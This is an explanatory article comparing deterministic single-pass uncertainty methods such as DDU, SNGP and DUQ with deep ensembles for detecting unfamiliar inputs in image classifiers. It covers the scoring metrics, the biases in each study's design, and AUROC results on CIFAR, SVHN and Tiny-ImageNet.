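# Deterministic Uncertainty Methods Compared with Deep Ensembles

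## What is being compared, and how is it scored?

A neural network that classifies images returns a label for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Uncertainty estimation attaches a number to each label so that a person or program can decide when to rely on the label. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten 3 that could equally be an 8. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

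Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, are the usual point of reference. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, typically about five, trained from different random starts. It averages their predicted probabilities and treats their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The compute needed to train and run an ensemble grows with the number of copies. Deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs), most of which date from 2020 or later, are an alternative that needs less compute. A DUM estimates uncertainty from a single forward pass through one network with fixed weights, usually by measuring how far the input's internal representation lies from those of the training data.

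The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still treats deep ensembles as the gold standard. It also rates three DUMs as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they need much less computation than ensembles. The ratings are qualitative, and how well they hold depends a good deal on what one measures.

### Why a softmax classifier can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

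In an ordinary classifier, a stack of layers turns the input into a vector of features, and a final linear layer turns the features into one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The softmax baseline in most comparisons is the top probability, or the entropy of the probabilities, from one such network.

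Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, trace the overconfidence to the final layer. A logit depends on where the features lie relative to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, but not on their distance from the training data. Suppose the logits in a two-class problem differ by 1, so the leading class gets a probability of 0.73. A feature vector ten times as far from the boundary has a logit gap of 10 and a probability of 0.99995, even if no training example is near it.

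Unfamiliar inputs do not always fall in such places. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained five softmax networks on the same toy data. All five had high entropy on ambiguous points between the classes, but on points outside the training data some had high entropy and others low, so a single network's entropy is of little use there.

A different output layer would help only if the features still distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and often they do not. Training rewards a classifier for separating the classes, so the network can discard any information that doesn't help with this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is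 the sign of x₁, with a little noise. The best classifier ignores x₂. An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1000 is clearly abnormal, but a network that has discarded x₂ gives it the same features as an ordinary input with x₁ = 1. The paper calls this effect feature collapse, meaning that the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

Whether the collapse is a fault depends on what x₂ stands for. A value of 1000 should raise an alarm if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the classifier should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell from the training labels which case applies, so detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features is somewhat unreliable.

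The effect is easy to produce. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a marked point well outside both clusters landed on top of one of them.

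They also report a test of telling CIFAR-10 photographs (small pictures in ten classes) from pictures of house numbers. A distance-sensitive output layer scored 0.498 on unconstrained features, where chance is 0.5, and the same kind of layer scored 0.959 on constrained features. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gap.

### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

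Let M networks give probabilities $p_m(y \mid x)$ for an input x. The ensemble predicts their mean,

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x),$$

and its predictive entropy is the entropy of that mean:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x)\,\log \bar p(y \mid x).$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the mutual information between the label and the choice of network:

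$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m].$$

Researchers interpret the mutual information as the epistemic part of the predictive entropy and the average entropy of the members as the aleatoric part. An example with two networks and two classes shows why. If both networks give each class a probability of one half, the predictive entropy and the average entropy of the members are both log 2, or 0.693. Because the two predictions are identical, the mutual information is zero, and all the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the input. If one network instead gives the first class a probability of one and the other gives the second class a probability of one, the mean prediction is still one half for each class, so the predictive entropy is still 0.693. But each member's entropy is now zero, so the mutual information is 0.693.

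In published comparisons, a "deep ensemble" may be scored by either predictive entropy or mutual information. Predictive entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so an ambiguous but familiar image can score as high as an unfamiliar one. Mukhoti and colleagues note that it has nevertheless often beaten mutual information at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They attribute this to the usual benchmark datasets, which contain so few ambiguous images that high entropy nearly always has an epistemic cause. If they are right, the advantage should shrink or reverse on datasets with more ambiguous images.

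The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than the formula makes it look. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that it is a modelling convention, in that the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

Ensemble members are also not guaranteed to disagree where they should. Liu and colleagues point out that if every member is confident far from the data, the ensemble is too. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues show this on "two moons", a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Their ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the crescents, and was confident even far from any training point. But two-dimensional toy problems are a poor guide to image classifiers, so this result is little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice.

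Mukhoti and colleagues also prove a result that favours the ensemble. If two inputs have about the same predictive entropy but one has clearly higher mutual information, some members of the ensemble must give that input the lower softmax entropy. So wherever an ensemble's mutual information ranks such a pair correctly, at least one of its members, used alone as a softmax baseline, would rank the pair incorrectly.

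### Keeping distances in the feature space

Several DUMs try to prevent feature collapse by tying distances between features to distances between inputs. For a feature extractor f and any two inputs, they aim for

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2),$$

where $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances in the input space and the feature space, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart and so rules out collapse. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features, which helps the classifier to generalize. An upper bound alone would not do, because a function that sends every input to the same point satisfies it perfectly.

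One way to encourage both bounds is a gradient penalty, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used in 2020. During training they add the term

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert_2^2 - 1\right)^2$$

to the loss, where $K_c(x)$ is the input's similarity to class c (the next part gives its formula) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term grows when the output reacts too strongly to the input and also when it reacts too weakly. A one-sided version, which punishes only the strong reactions, gave clearly worse uncertainty on the two moons. They call their explanation of this speculative, since the penalty has no effect in directions orthogonal to the local gradient and collapse therefore remains mathematically possible.

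Spectral normalization is cheaper and more common. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and so caps how far the layer can push two inputs apart. That secures the upper bound. The lower bound comes from the architecture. In a residual network each block adds a correction to its own input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, then

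$$\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

and by the same reasoning the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + α. This is why DUMs that rely on spectral normalization need residual connections.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply from block to block. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance may shrink to about a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. The formal result also assumes that features and inputs have the same number of dimensions, but real classifiers compress their inputs and must lose some information. Liu and colleagues therefore aim only to preserve distances approximately, and they treat the cap as a setting to tune.

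A more basic question is which distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) argues that Euclidean distance between images means little, and suggests that this is why a stronger constraint did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in its tests.

### How each method turns one pass into a score

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) describes a structure that these methods share. An encoder maps the input to a feature vector z, and an uncertainty head maps z to a label and a score. The methods differ in the head and in how they keep the features from collapsing.

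DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps one centroid per class, a running average of the features of that class's training examples. It measures an input's similarity to each centroid as

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the centroid, n its length, $W_c$ a learned matrix and σ a length scale, and it predicts the most similar class. The uncertainty, in the notation of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), is $1 - \max_c K_c(x)$: zero at a centroid and close to one far from all of them.

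DUQ has no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Mukhoti and colleagues object that it gives an ambiguous image a score similar to that of an unfamiliar one. The ambiguous image's features lie between two centroids, but similarity decays so fast with distance that the image is scored as far from both.

SNGP and DUE replace the final linear layer with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. With the usual kernel, its variance is small near the training points and rises towards a maximum away from them. An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation for large datasets, so the two methods use different approximations.

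Liu and colleagues developed SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which expands the features into a fixed set of random cosine functions. This reduces the Gaussian process to a Bayesian linear model whose variance has a closed-form approximation. For the final score, Postels and colleagues use the Dempster–Shafer metric, which is computed from the logits, while Mukhoti and colleagues use the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

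DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, also uses spectral normalization but summarizes the training set with a small number of learned reference points in the feature space (ten are enough on CIFAR-10). DUE's score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

DUE's developers object that SNGP uses a fixed number of random functions, so its variance shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, even in regions without data. In their one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was large after 1,000 training points and nearly gone after a million, while DUE's stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues state that their goal was a simple baseline with little change to ordinary training, not a closer approximation of the exact Gaussian process.

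DDU, MIR and DCU measure feature density: how likely the input's features are under a distribution fitted to the training features. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) trains a softmax classifier with spectral normalization. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues fit one Gaussian per class to the features and compute

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\, q(z \mid y).$$

DDU treats low density as high epistemic uncertainty and uses the same network's softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Postels and colleagues describe DDU's density score slightly differently, as the likelihood under the most probable Gaussian alone. The two versions nearly agree when one Gaussian dominates the sum, but "DDU" results from different papers may not be based on exactly the same score.

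During training, MIR adds a second network to reconstruct the input from the hidden features, which discourages the classifier from discarding information. It then fits one Gaussian per class, as DDU does, and uses the negative log-likelihood of the whole mixture as its score.

DCU first pretrains its network with a contrastive objective, which trains it to tell individual images apart, and keeps that objective while training on the classes. Its uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood under the most probable class Gaussian. The pretraining is long, uses a lot of data augmentation and also raises accuracy, so a good result for DCU does not by itself show that its uncertainty score is good.

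PostNet and NatPN convert density into evidence, a count of imaginary observations. PostNet (Posterior Network) learns one flexible density per class together with the classifier and sets

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class c. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. Far from the training features every density is close to zero, all the α values fall to 1, and the prediction becomes uniform.

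NatPN (Natural Posterior Network) also derives evidence from a density over the features. It combines that evidence with a uniform prediction that counts as a fixed number of prior observations, so its output is close to uniform where the density is low.

### What the measures reward

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling inputs from outside the training distribution apart from inputs within it. It is usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing an uncertainty threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

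The result depends heavily on which OOD data is used. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the related photographs of CIFAR-100 are near OOD and the house numbers of SVHN are far OOD. The software package and benchmark *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction with newer datasets.

Correctness AUROC applies the same formula to wrong and correct predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Postels and colleagues observe that a detector could do well on OOD inputs without using any information about the classifier, but ranking the classifier's errors well requires such information.

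Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the probabilities themselves. With $\hat y$ for the predicted label, y for the true one and $\hat p$ for the stated confidence, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\,\big|\,P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p) - \hat p\,\big|\,\Big].$$

To estimate expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 80% and 70 of them are right, its gap is 0.10. A predictor with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. Liu and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies.

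The Brier score avoids that problem. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over predictions. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. It therefore rewards predictions for being informative as well as calibrated.

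Selective prediction means answering only when the uncertainty is low enough. Coverage is the share of inputs answered. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC) averages the accuracy on the answered inputs over all levels of coverage. Hofman and colleagues compute the same area by raising the share of rejected inputs from zero towards one. They use total uncertainty for this test and epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, so the same method can have a different uncertainty score in each test.

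AUAC tends to be higher for more accurate models, because even a random order of answers gives an area equal to the model's overall accuracy. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than single networks, so part of any lead they have on AUAC may come from accuracy alone. Postels and colleagues therefore use the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). They divide the accuracy at each level of coverage by the accuracy of a random order, average the ratios and subtract 1 to get the AULC. They then divide this by the AULC of a perfect order. A random order scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and an order that puts errors first scores below 0.

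Four predictions are enough to work through the ranking measures. In order of rising uncertainty they are correct, correct, wrong and correct.

| Coverage | Prediction added | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | correct | 1.000 |
| 50% | correct | 1.000 |
| 75% | wrong | 0.667 |
| 100% | correct | 0.750 |

The single error has higher uncertainty than two of the three correct predictions, so the correctness AUROC is 2/3, or 0.667. The AUAC is the mean of the last column, 0.854. A random order would have an expected accuracy of 0.75 at every coverage, so the AULC is 0.854 / 0.75 − 1 = 0.139. A perfect order would put the error last, with accuracies of 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, a mean of 0.9375 and an AULC of 0.25. The rAULC is 0.139 / 0.25, or 0.556. If the error had come first, the correctness AUROC would have been 0 and the rAULC −1.44, so rAULC can fall below −1.

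These figures depend only on the order of the uncertainties, not on their size. Suppose the problem has two classes and the four predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average confidence is 0.75, which equals the accuracy, so with all four in one bin the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.35. If the confidences rise to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the order and every ranking measure stay the same, but the ECE rises to 0.225 and the Brier score to 0.47.

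Postels and colleagues use the word "calibration" for what correctness AUROC and rAULC measure. They do this because most DUMs produce a distance or a density rather than a probability, so ECE does not apply. When they call a DUM poorly calibrated, they mean that it ranks errors badly. "Error ranking" is a clearer name for this property, and "probability calibration" is better kept for what ECE measures.

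Mukhoti and colleagues report an ECE for DDU, which they calculate from the network's softmax output after separately correcting the probabilities. The calculation does not use the feature density, so this ECE does not measure how well the density estimates uncertainty.

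## Who ran the comparisons, and under what conditions?

Deep ensembles became the method to beat under distribution shift largely because of one study, which tested no distance-based DUM. Later studies tested DUMs against ensembles, but with different networks, data and tuning, and some of those choices favour one side.

### How ensembles became the standard

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared seven methods on inputs that drift away from the training data. The team, from Google and DeepMind, included Balaji Lakshminarayanan, one of the three inventors of deep ensembles.

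Of the seven methods, the softmax baseline and temperature scaling each use a single ordinary network. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number fitted on validation data. Two other methods treat the whole network as random. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages many forward passes, each with a random part of the network switched off, and stochastic variational inference learns a distribution over the weights. Two more apply these ideas to only the last layer. The seventh is a deep ensemble of ten networks.

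The researchers ran these comparisons on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts, and 37 million records of online adverts. The networks ranged from a small convolutional one for the digits to a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They shifted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. Except on ImageNet, they tuned every method's settings to maximize log-likelihood, also a proper scoring rule, on a validation set.

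Most methods were about equally well calibrated at low levels of corruption, but the gaps grew as the corruption became more severe. Across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 0.127 for the softmax baseline, 0.049 for temperature scaling and 0.037 for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, which reflects the harder corruptions, the figures were 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110, respectively. The order was the same on ImageNet, with upper-quartile figures of 0.164, 0.129 and 0.053. The ensemble also had the best Brier score at every quartile on both datasets.

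The ensemble led in ECE overall, but at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling (0.022) and MC dropout (0.021) were slightly better calibrated than the ensemble (0.031), and MC dropout was also marginally ahead at the median. Temperature scaling does well on mild shifts because its single parameter is fitted to clean images, and that parameter stays the same however degraded the images get.

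An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might have come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in the single networks. The larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. The researchers also tried ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the benefit. This result is the main empirical support for the five-member ensembles in later studies, though it concerns Brier scores and not OOD detection.

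The ensemble was not the best method on every test. Variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST, although it was hard to get working on larger problems. On the advertising data, MC dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers randomized more than 60% of the categorical entries, and the ensemble's ECE was only average. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar and unfamiliar species, the ensemble performed best, yet fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. The study shows that ensembles were the best of the methods available in 2019 on most measures, but it does not establish that they are reliable.

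The study by Ovadia and colleagues provides little evidence about DUMs, most of which did not exist yet. They also left out methods that model the density of the inputs or add a separate OOD detector, because they thought it would be hard to compare such different methods fairly. In an appendix, they tested a Gaussian process as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which is the basic idea of SNGP and DUE. It did no better than the other two last-layer methods, which were worse than the plain softmax network on shifted images. But they mention no spectral normalization or other safeguard against feature collapse, so this is weak evidence about SNGP or DUE.

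Most of the 2019 results concern accuracy and the quality of probabilities, so they could not have covered a DUM that outputs only a density. For completely unfamiliar inputs, the researchers plotted the distributions of confidence and entropy but did not compute an OOD AUROC.

### The later studies

Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, tested it in two papers, from 2020 and 2022. Lakshminarayanan was a co-author here too, so the team also had a stake in ensembles. For CIFAR-10 they used Wide-ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, which later studies adopted. They also tested SNGP on language data. Postels and colleagues describe those language tasks as toy problems, and say they ran their own tests partly because earlier ones covered a narrow range.

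Mukhoti and colleagues, at Oxford, developed DDU and tested it in the same paper. Two of them, Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal, had also worked on DUQ, one of the methods DDU was meant to improve on. For the main comparison, the team used Wide-ResNet-28-10 and averaged results over 25 runs, the most of any study here. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured OOD detection with SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). For the CIFAR-10 models, they also used CIFAR-100 and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They repeated the CIFAR tests on three other architectures.

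The paper compares DDU with a five-member ensemble and reports both the ensemble's predictive entropy and its mutual information. On ImageNet the ensemble has three members, and its scores have no error bars. The OOD data for ImageNet is ImageNet-O, a set of images collected to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. The paper also tests active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from. On clean MNIST digits, DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled examples. A three-member ensemble needed 155 when it chose by mutual information and 185 when it chose by predictive entropy, and the softmax baseline needed 245.

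Postels and colleagues, mainly at ETH Zurich, tested whether DUMs are practical. They compared six DUMs (DUQ, SNGP, DDU, MIR, DCU and PostNet) with the softmax baseline, MC dropout and a deep ensemble whose size they do not state in the main text. Every method used the same ResNet-50 backbone, was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and was tested on CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, which apply 15 corruptions at five severities. All results are averages over five runs.

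They then tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, using a 50-layer residual network called DRN-A-50. One test set, Cityscapes-C, applies the same artificial corruptions to photographs of streets. They made the other, CARLA-C, by driving through four simulated towns. The training images show the sun directly overhead, while in the test images it sinks step by step to five degrees below the horizon, or rain is added in four stages. These changes are closer to what a driving system would meet than blur added by a program, although the images are still synthetic.

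*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier et al., 2023) compares versions of two DUMs, NatPN and DUE, with one another to find out which design choices matter. It therefore provides evidence on how to build a DUM, but cannot settle whether a DUM matches an ensemble.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) covers the most methods. Its three authors, at or near Tübingen, reimplemented nineteen methods, and they had not invented any of the DUMs they tested. They ran all nineteen on CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-28-10, and all except DUQ on ImageNet with ResNet-50, where DUQ had memory and stability problems. They ran each method with five random seeds, and the project took about 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics card.

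The table leaves out the SNGP papers and the study by Charpentier and colleagues.

| Study | Testers' own methods | Backbone | Training data | Ensemble size | Runs | Selection of settings or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues (2019) | Deep ensembles | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and others | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, text, adverts, DNA | 10 | 10 on MNIST | Validation log-likelihood, except on ImageNet |
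| Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) | DDU, DUQ | Wide-ResNet-28-10 and others | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 5 (3 on ImageNet) | 25 on CIFAR | Two ensemble scores, both reported |
| Postels and colleagues (2022) | MIR | ResNet-50, DRN-A-50 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Cityscapes, CARLA | Not in main text | 5 | Regularization strength by validation loss |
| *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) | None of the DUMs | Wide-ResNet-28-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 5 | 5 | Validation correctness AUROC; best of 14 scores |

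Studies that use the same dataset can still have networks that differ a lot in accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues' softmax baseline classifies 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while Postels and colleagues' classifies 88.2%. On CIFAR-100 the accuracies are 80.3% and 61.0%, so the weaker network makes about twice as many mistakes. The two papers use different backbones and training, and we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap. If the papers disagree about a method such as DDU, the disagreement may therefore come from the networks rather than the method.

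### How the design can tilt the result

Developers know their own method better than its rivals and may give it more attention. In the DDU paper, for example, Mukhoti and colleagues made small changes to the standard residual network to make its features more sensitive to the input, and these changes may well suit DDU best. We see no sign that they ran the comparison unfairly, and they were more careful than most in doing 25 runs. Still, a result that only a method's developers have obtained deserves less weight than one that others have reproduced. The concern applies to ensembles too, since Lakshminarayanan, who helped develop them, also took part in the 2019 study. But Janis Postels had helped develop MIR, and it did poorly in his team's later comparison.

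Tuning is a less visible source of bias. Postels and colleagues chose each DUM's regularization strength, which is supposed to prevent feature collapse, by the loss on validation data. That loss mainly reflects how well the model predicts labels on familiar images. If stronger regularization slightly reduces accuracy but improves uncertainty estimates, this procedure will pick too weak a setting. An ordinary deep ensemble has no equivalent setting, so any harm affects only the DUMs. Still, a user without examples of unfamiliar inputs could hardly do better, and tuning on the OOD test data would have been much worse.

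*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* instead tuned the learning rate and weight decay for correctness AUROC on validation images, using ten rounds of automatic search. This should help every method rank errors well, but the same settings may not be the best for OOD detection. A DUM built for OOD detection may therefore look worse on that task than it could.

The same benchmark also selects scores after the fact. For methods that yield several predictions per input, such as ensembles and SNGP, it compares fourteen ways of reducing them to a single number and reports the best one for each task. The aim was to compare methods rather than scores, because the score that the literature recommends for a task is often not the one that works best. But DUQ had only its standard score, and DDU used its density for OOD detection and the best available alternative for the other tasks.

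Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all of them are equally good. If fourteen scores each have a true AUROC of 0.800, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of the fourteen will average about 0.809. Real scores for the same method are strongly correlated, so the gain from luck would be smaller. The larger problem is probably that some scores really do suit a task better, and a user can't know which without labelled examples of that task. On ImageNet, the shallow ensemble, a variant whose members share most of their layers to save computation, lost its whole advantage over the softmax baseline when its best scores were replaced with the theoretically recommended ones.

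The starting weights of the ensemble members also matter. The appendix of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* describes its deep ensemble as five independently trained networks. According to the same appendix, all the ImageNet networks started from the same published pretrained weights and were then fine-tuned for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). This implies that the five ImageNet members shared a starting point and differed only in their fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues started each member from its own random weights, as the usual definition of a deep ensemble requires.

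Ensemble members that share an initialization probably disagree less, so the ImageNet results may understate how well a deep ensemble performs when its members are initialized separately. The benchmark doesn't include such an ensemble on ImageNet, so the size of the effect is unknown. The problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch.

In their timing tables, the mean, minimum and maximum times differ for most methods but are identical for the deep ensemble. Perhaps the authors combined their five seeds into one ensemble instead of training five ensembles. If so, the ensemble's results have no error bars, and small differences between it and other methods mean little. The number of runs also matters in other comparisons, because the standard error of an average is about 2.2 times as large with five runs as with 25.

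Another bias comes from mixing easy and hard images. For their main error-ranking figures, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean test set and all five severities of a corruption before computing the AUROC. A classifier might get 10% of clean images and 50% of corrupted ones wrong, with an uncertainty score that only separates clean images from corrupted ones. Within either group, the score is no better than chance at ranking errors, with a correctness AUROC of 0.5. Pooling equal numbers of both raises the AUROC to 0.74, because most of the errors are among the corrupted images. Pooling therefore favors methods that detect corruption, which should help DUMs that are good at OOD detection. The paper's separate plots for each severity avoid this problem.

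The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) also covers different tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues mostly use it for images from other datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the OOD images are mildly corrupted versions of the test images, and their labels still apply. One of the methods it tests, the Mahalanobis detector, measures distances in feature space much as DUMs do, but it also trains on OOD images with the same corruptions at the same severity as the main test. The detector led in that test but lost its lead when the severity rose by one level.

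The averages leave out some failures. DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100 in either the DDU paper or the study by Postels and colleagues, who attribute this to noisy class centroids, and it failed again on segmentation. Postels and colleagues also left DCU out of the segmentation tests because its pretraining needs too much computation, and PostNet because its training was unstable. A missing entry does not lower a method's average, so the scores alone give too favourable a picture of DUMs as a group.

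## Which detects unfamiliar inputs better, near and far from the training data?

On CIFAR images, the best DUMs detect far OOD inputs at least as well as deep ensembles, and sometimes much better. On near OOD inputs, results conflict across studies, and many of the gaps are small. The results date from 2020 to 2022, and every team had helped develop at least one of the DUMs it tested.

### House numbers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

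The most precise figures come from Mukhoti and colleagues, who averaged over 25 runs. The table shows their AUROC percentages, all for Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs of animals and everyday objects, so it is closer to CIFAR than images of house numbers are.

| Method | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 model, Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 model, SVHN | CIFAR-100 model, Tiny-ImageNet |
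|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 94.44 ± 0.43 | 89.39 ± 0.06 | 88.42 ± 0.05 | 77.42 ± 0.57 | 81.53 ± 0.05 |
| DUQ | 93.71 ± 0.61 | 85.92 ± 0.35 | 86.83 ± 0.12 | – | – |
| SNGP | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 91.13 ± 0.15 | 89.97 ± 0.19 | 85.71 ± 0.81 | 78.85 ± 0.43 |
| DDU | 97.86 ± 0.19 | 91.34 ± 0.04 | 91.07 ± 0.05 | 87.53 ± 0.62 | 83.13 ± 0.06 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.73 ± 0.31 | 92.13 ± 0.02 | 90.06 ± 0.03 | 79.54 ± 0.91 | 82.95 ± 0.09 |
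| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.18 ± 0.19 | 91.33 ± 0.03 | 90.90 ± 0.03 | 77.00 ± 1.54 | 82.82 ± 0.04 |

For the CIFAR-10 models, DDU and the ensemble are tied at detecting house numbers. DDU's lead of 0.13 points is smaller than either method's spread. The spreads are probably standard errors, because the baseline's accuracy has a spread of only 0.02 points, or two test images out of 10,000, and separately trained networks would vary more than that. Even if the spreads were standard deviations, the lead would be less than two standard errors.

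On CIFAR-100, the ensemble leads DDU by 0.79 points. This is many times the spreads, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the difference is small in practice. Out of 10,000 random pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 image, the ensemble would put about 787 in the wrong order, DDU 866 and the softmax baseline 1,061. On Tiny-ImageNet, DDU is slightly ahead of the better of the ensemble's two scores.

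The other two DUMs, DUQ and SNGP, do less well. DUQ scores about the same as the softmax baseline on house numbers, given the spreads, but 3.5 points below it on CIFAR-100. SNGP beats the baseline on both sets of photographs but scores below the ensemble in all three CIFAR-10 columns.

DDU leads the ensemble by eight points when the models are trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the largest gap in the table. Part of this lead seems to come from DDU's network rather than its density score. When Mukhoti and colleagues scored the same spectrally normalized network by plain softmax entropy, it reached 85.37, well above the ensemble, whose members had no spectral normalization. An ensemble of normalized networks might have closed much of the gap, but the paper does not include one.

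The same team repeated these tests with three other architectures that have shortcut connections: ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. Across all four architectures and the five pairs of datasets, there are 20 comparisons between DDU and an ensemble. DDU's average is above the ensemble's better score in 18 of them, and both exceptions are CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-100. However, most of the gaps are too small to mean much. Only seven are more than twice the combined spread of the two methods. Six of these favour DDU, including five for models trained on CIFAR-100, and one favours the ensemble.

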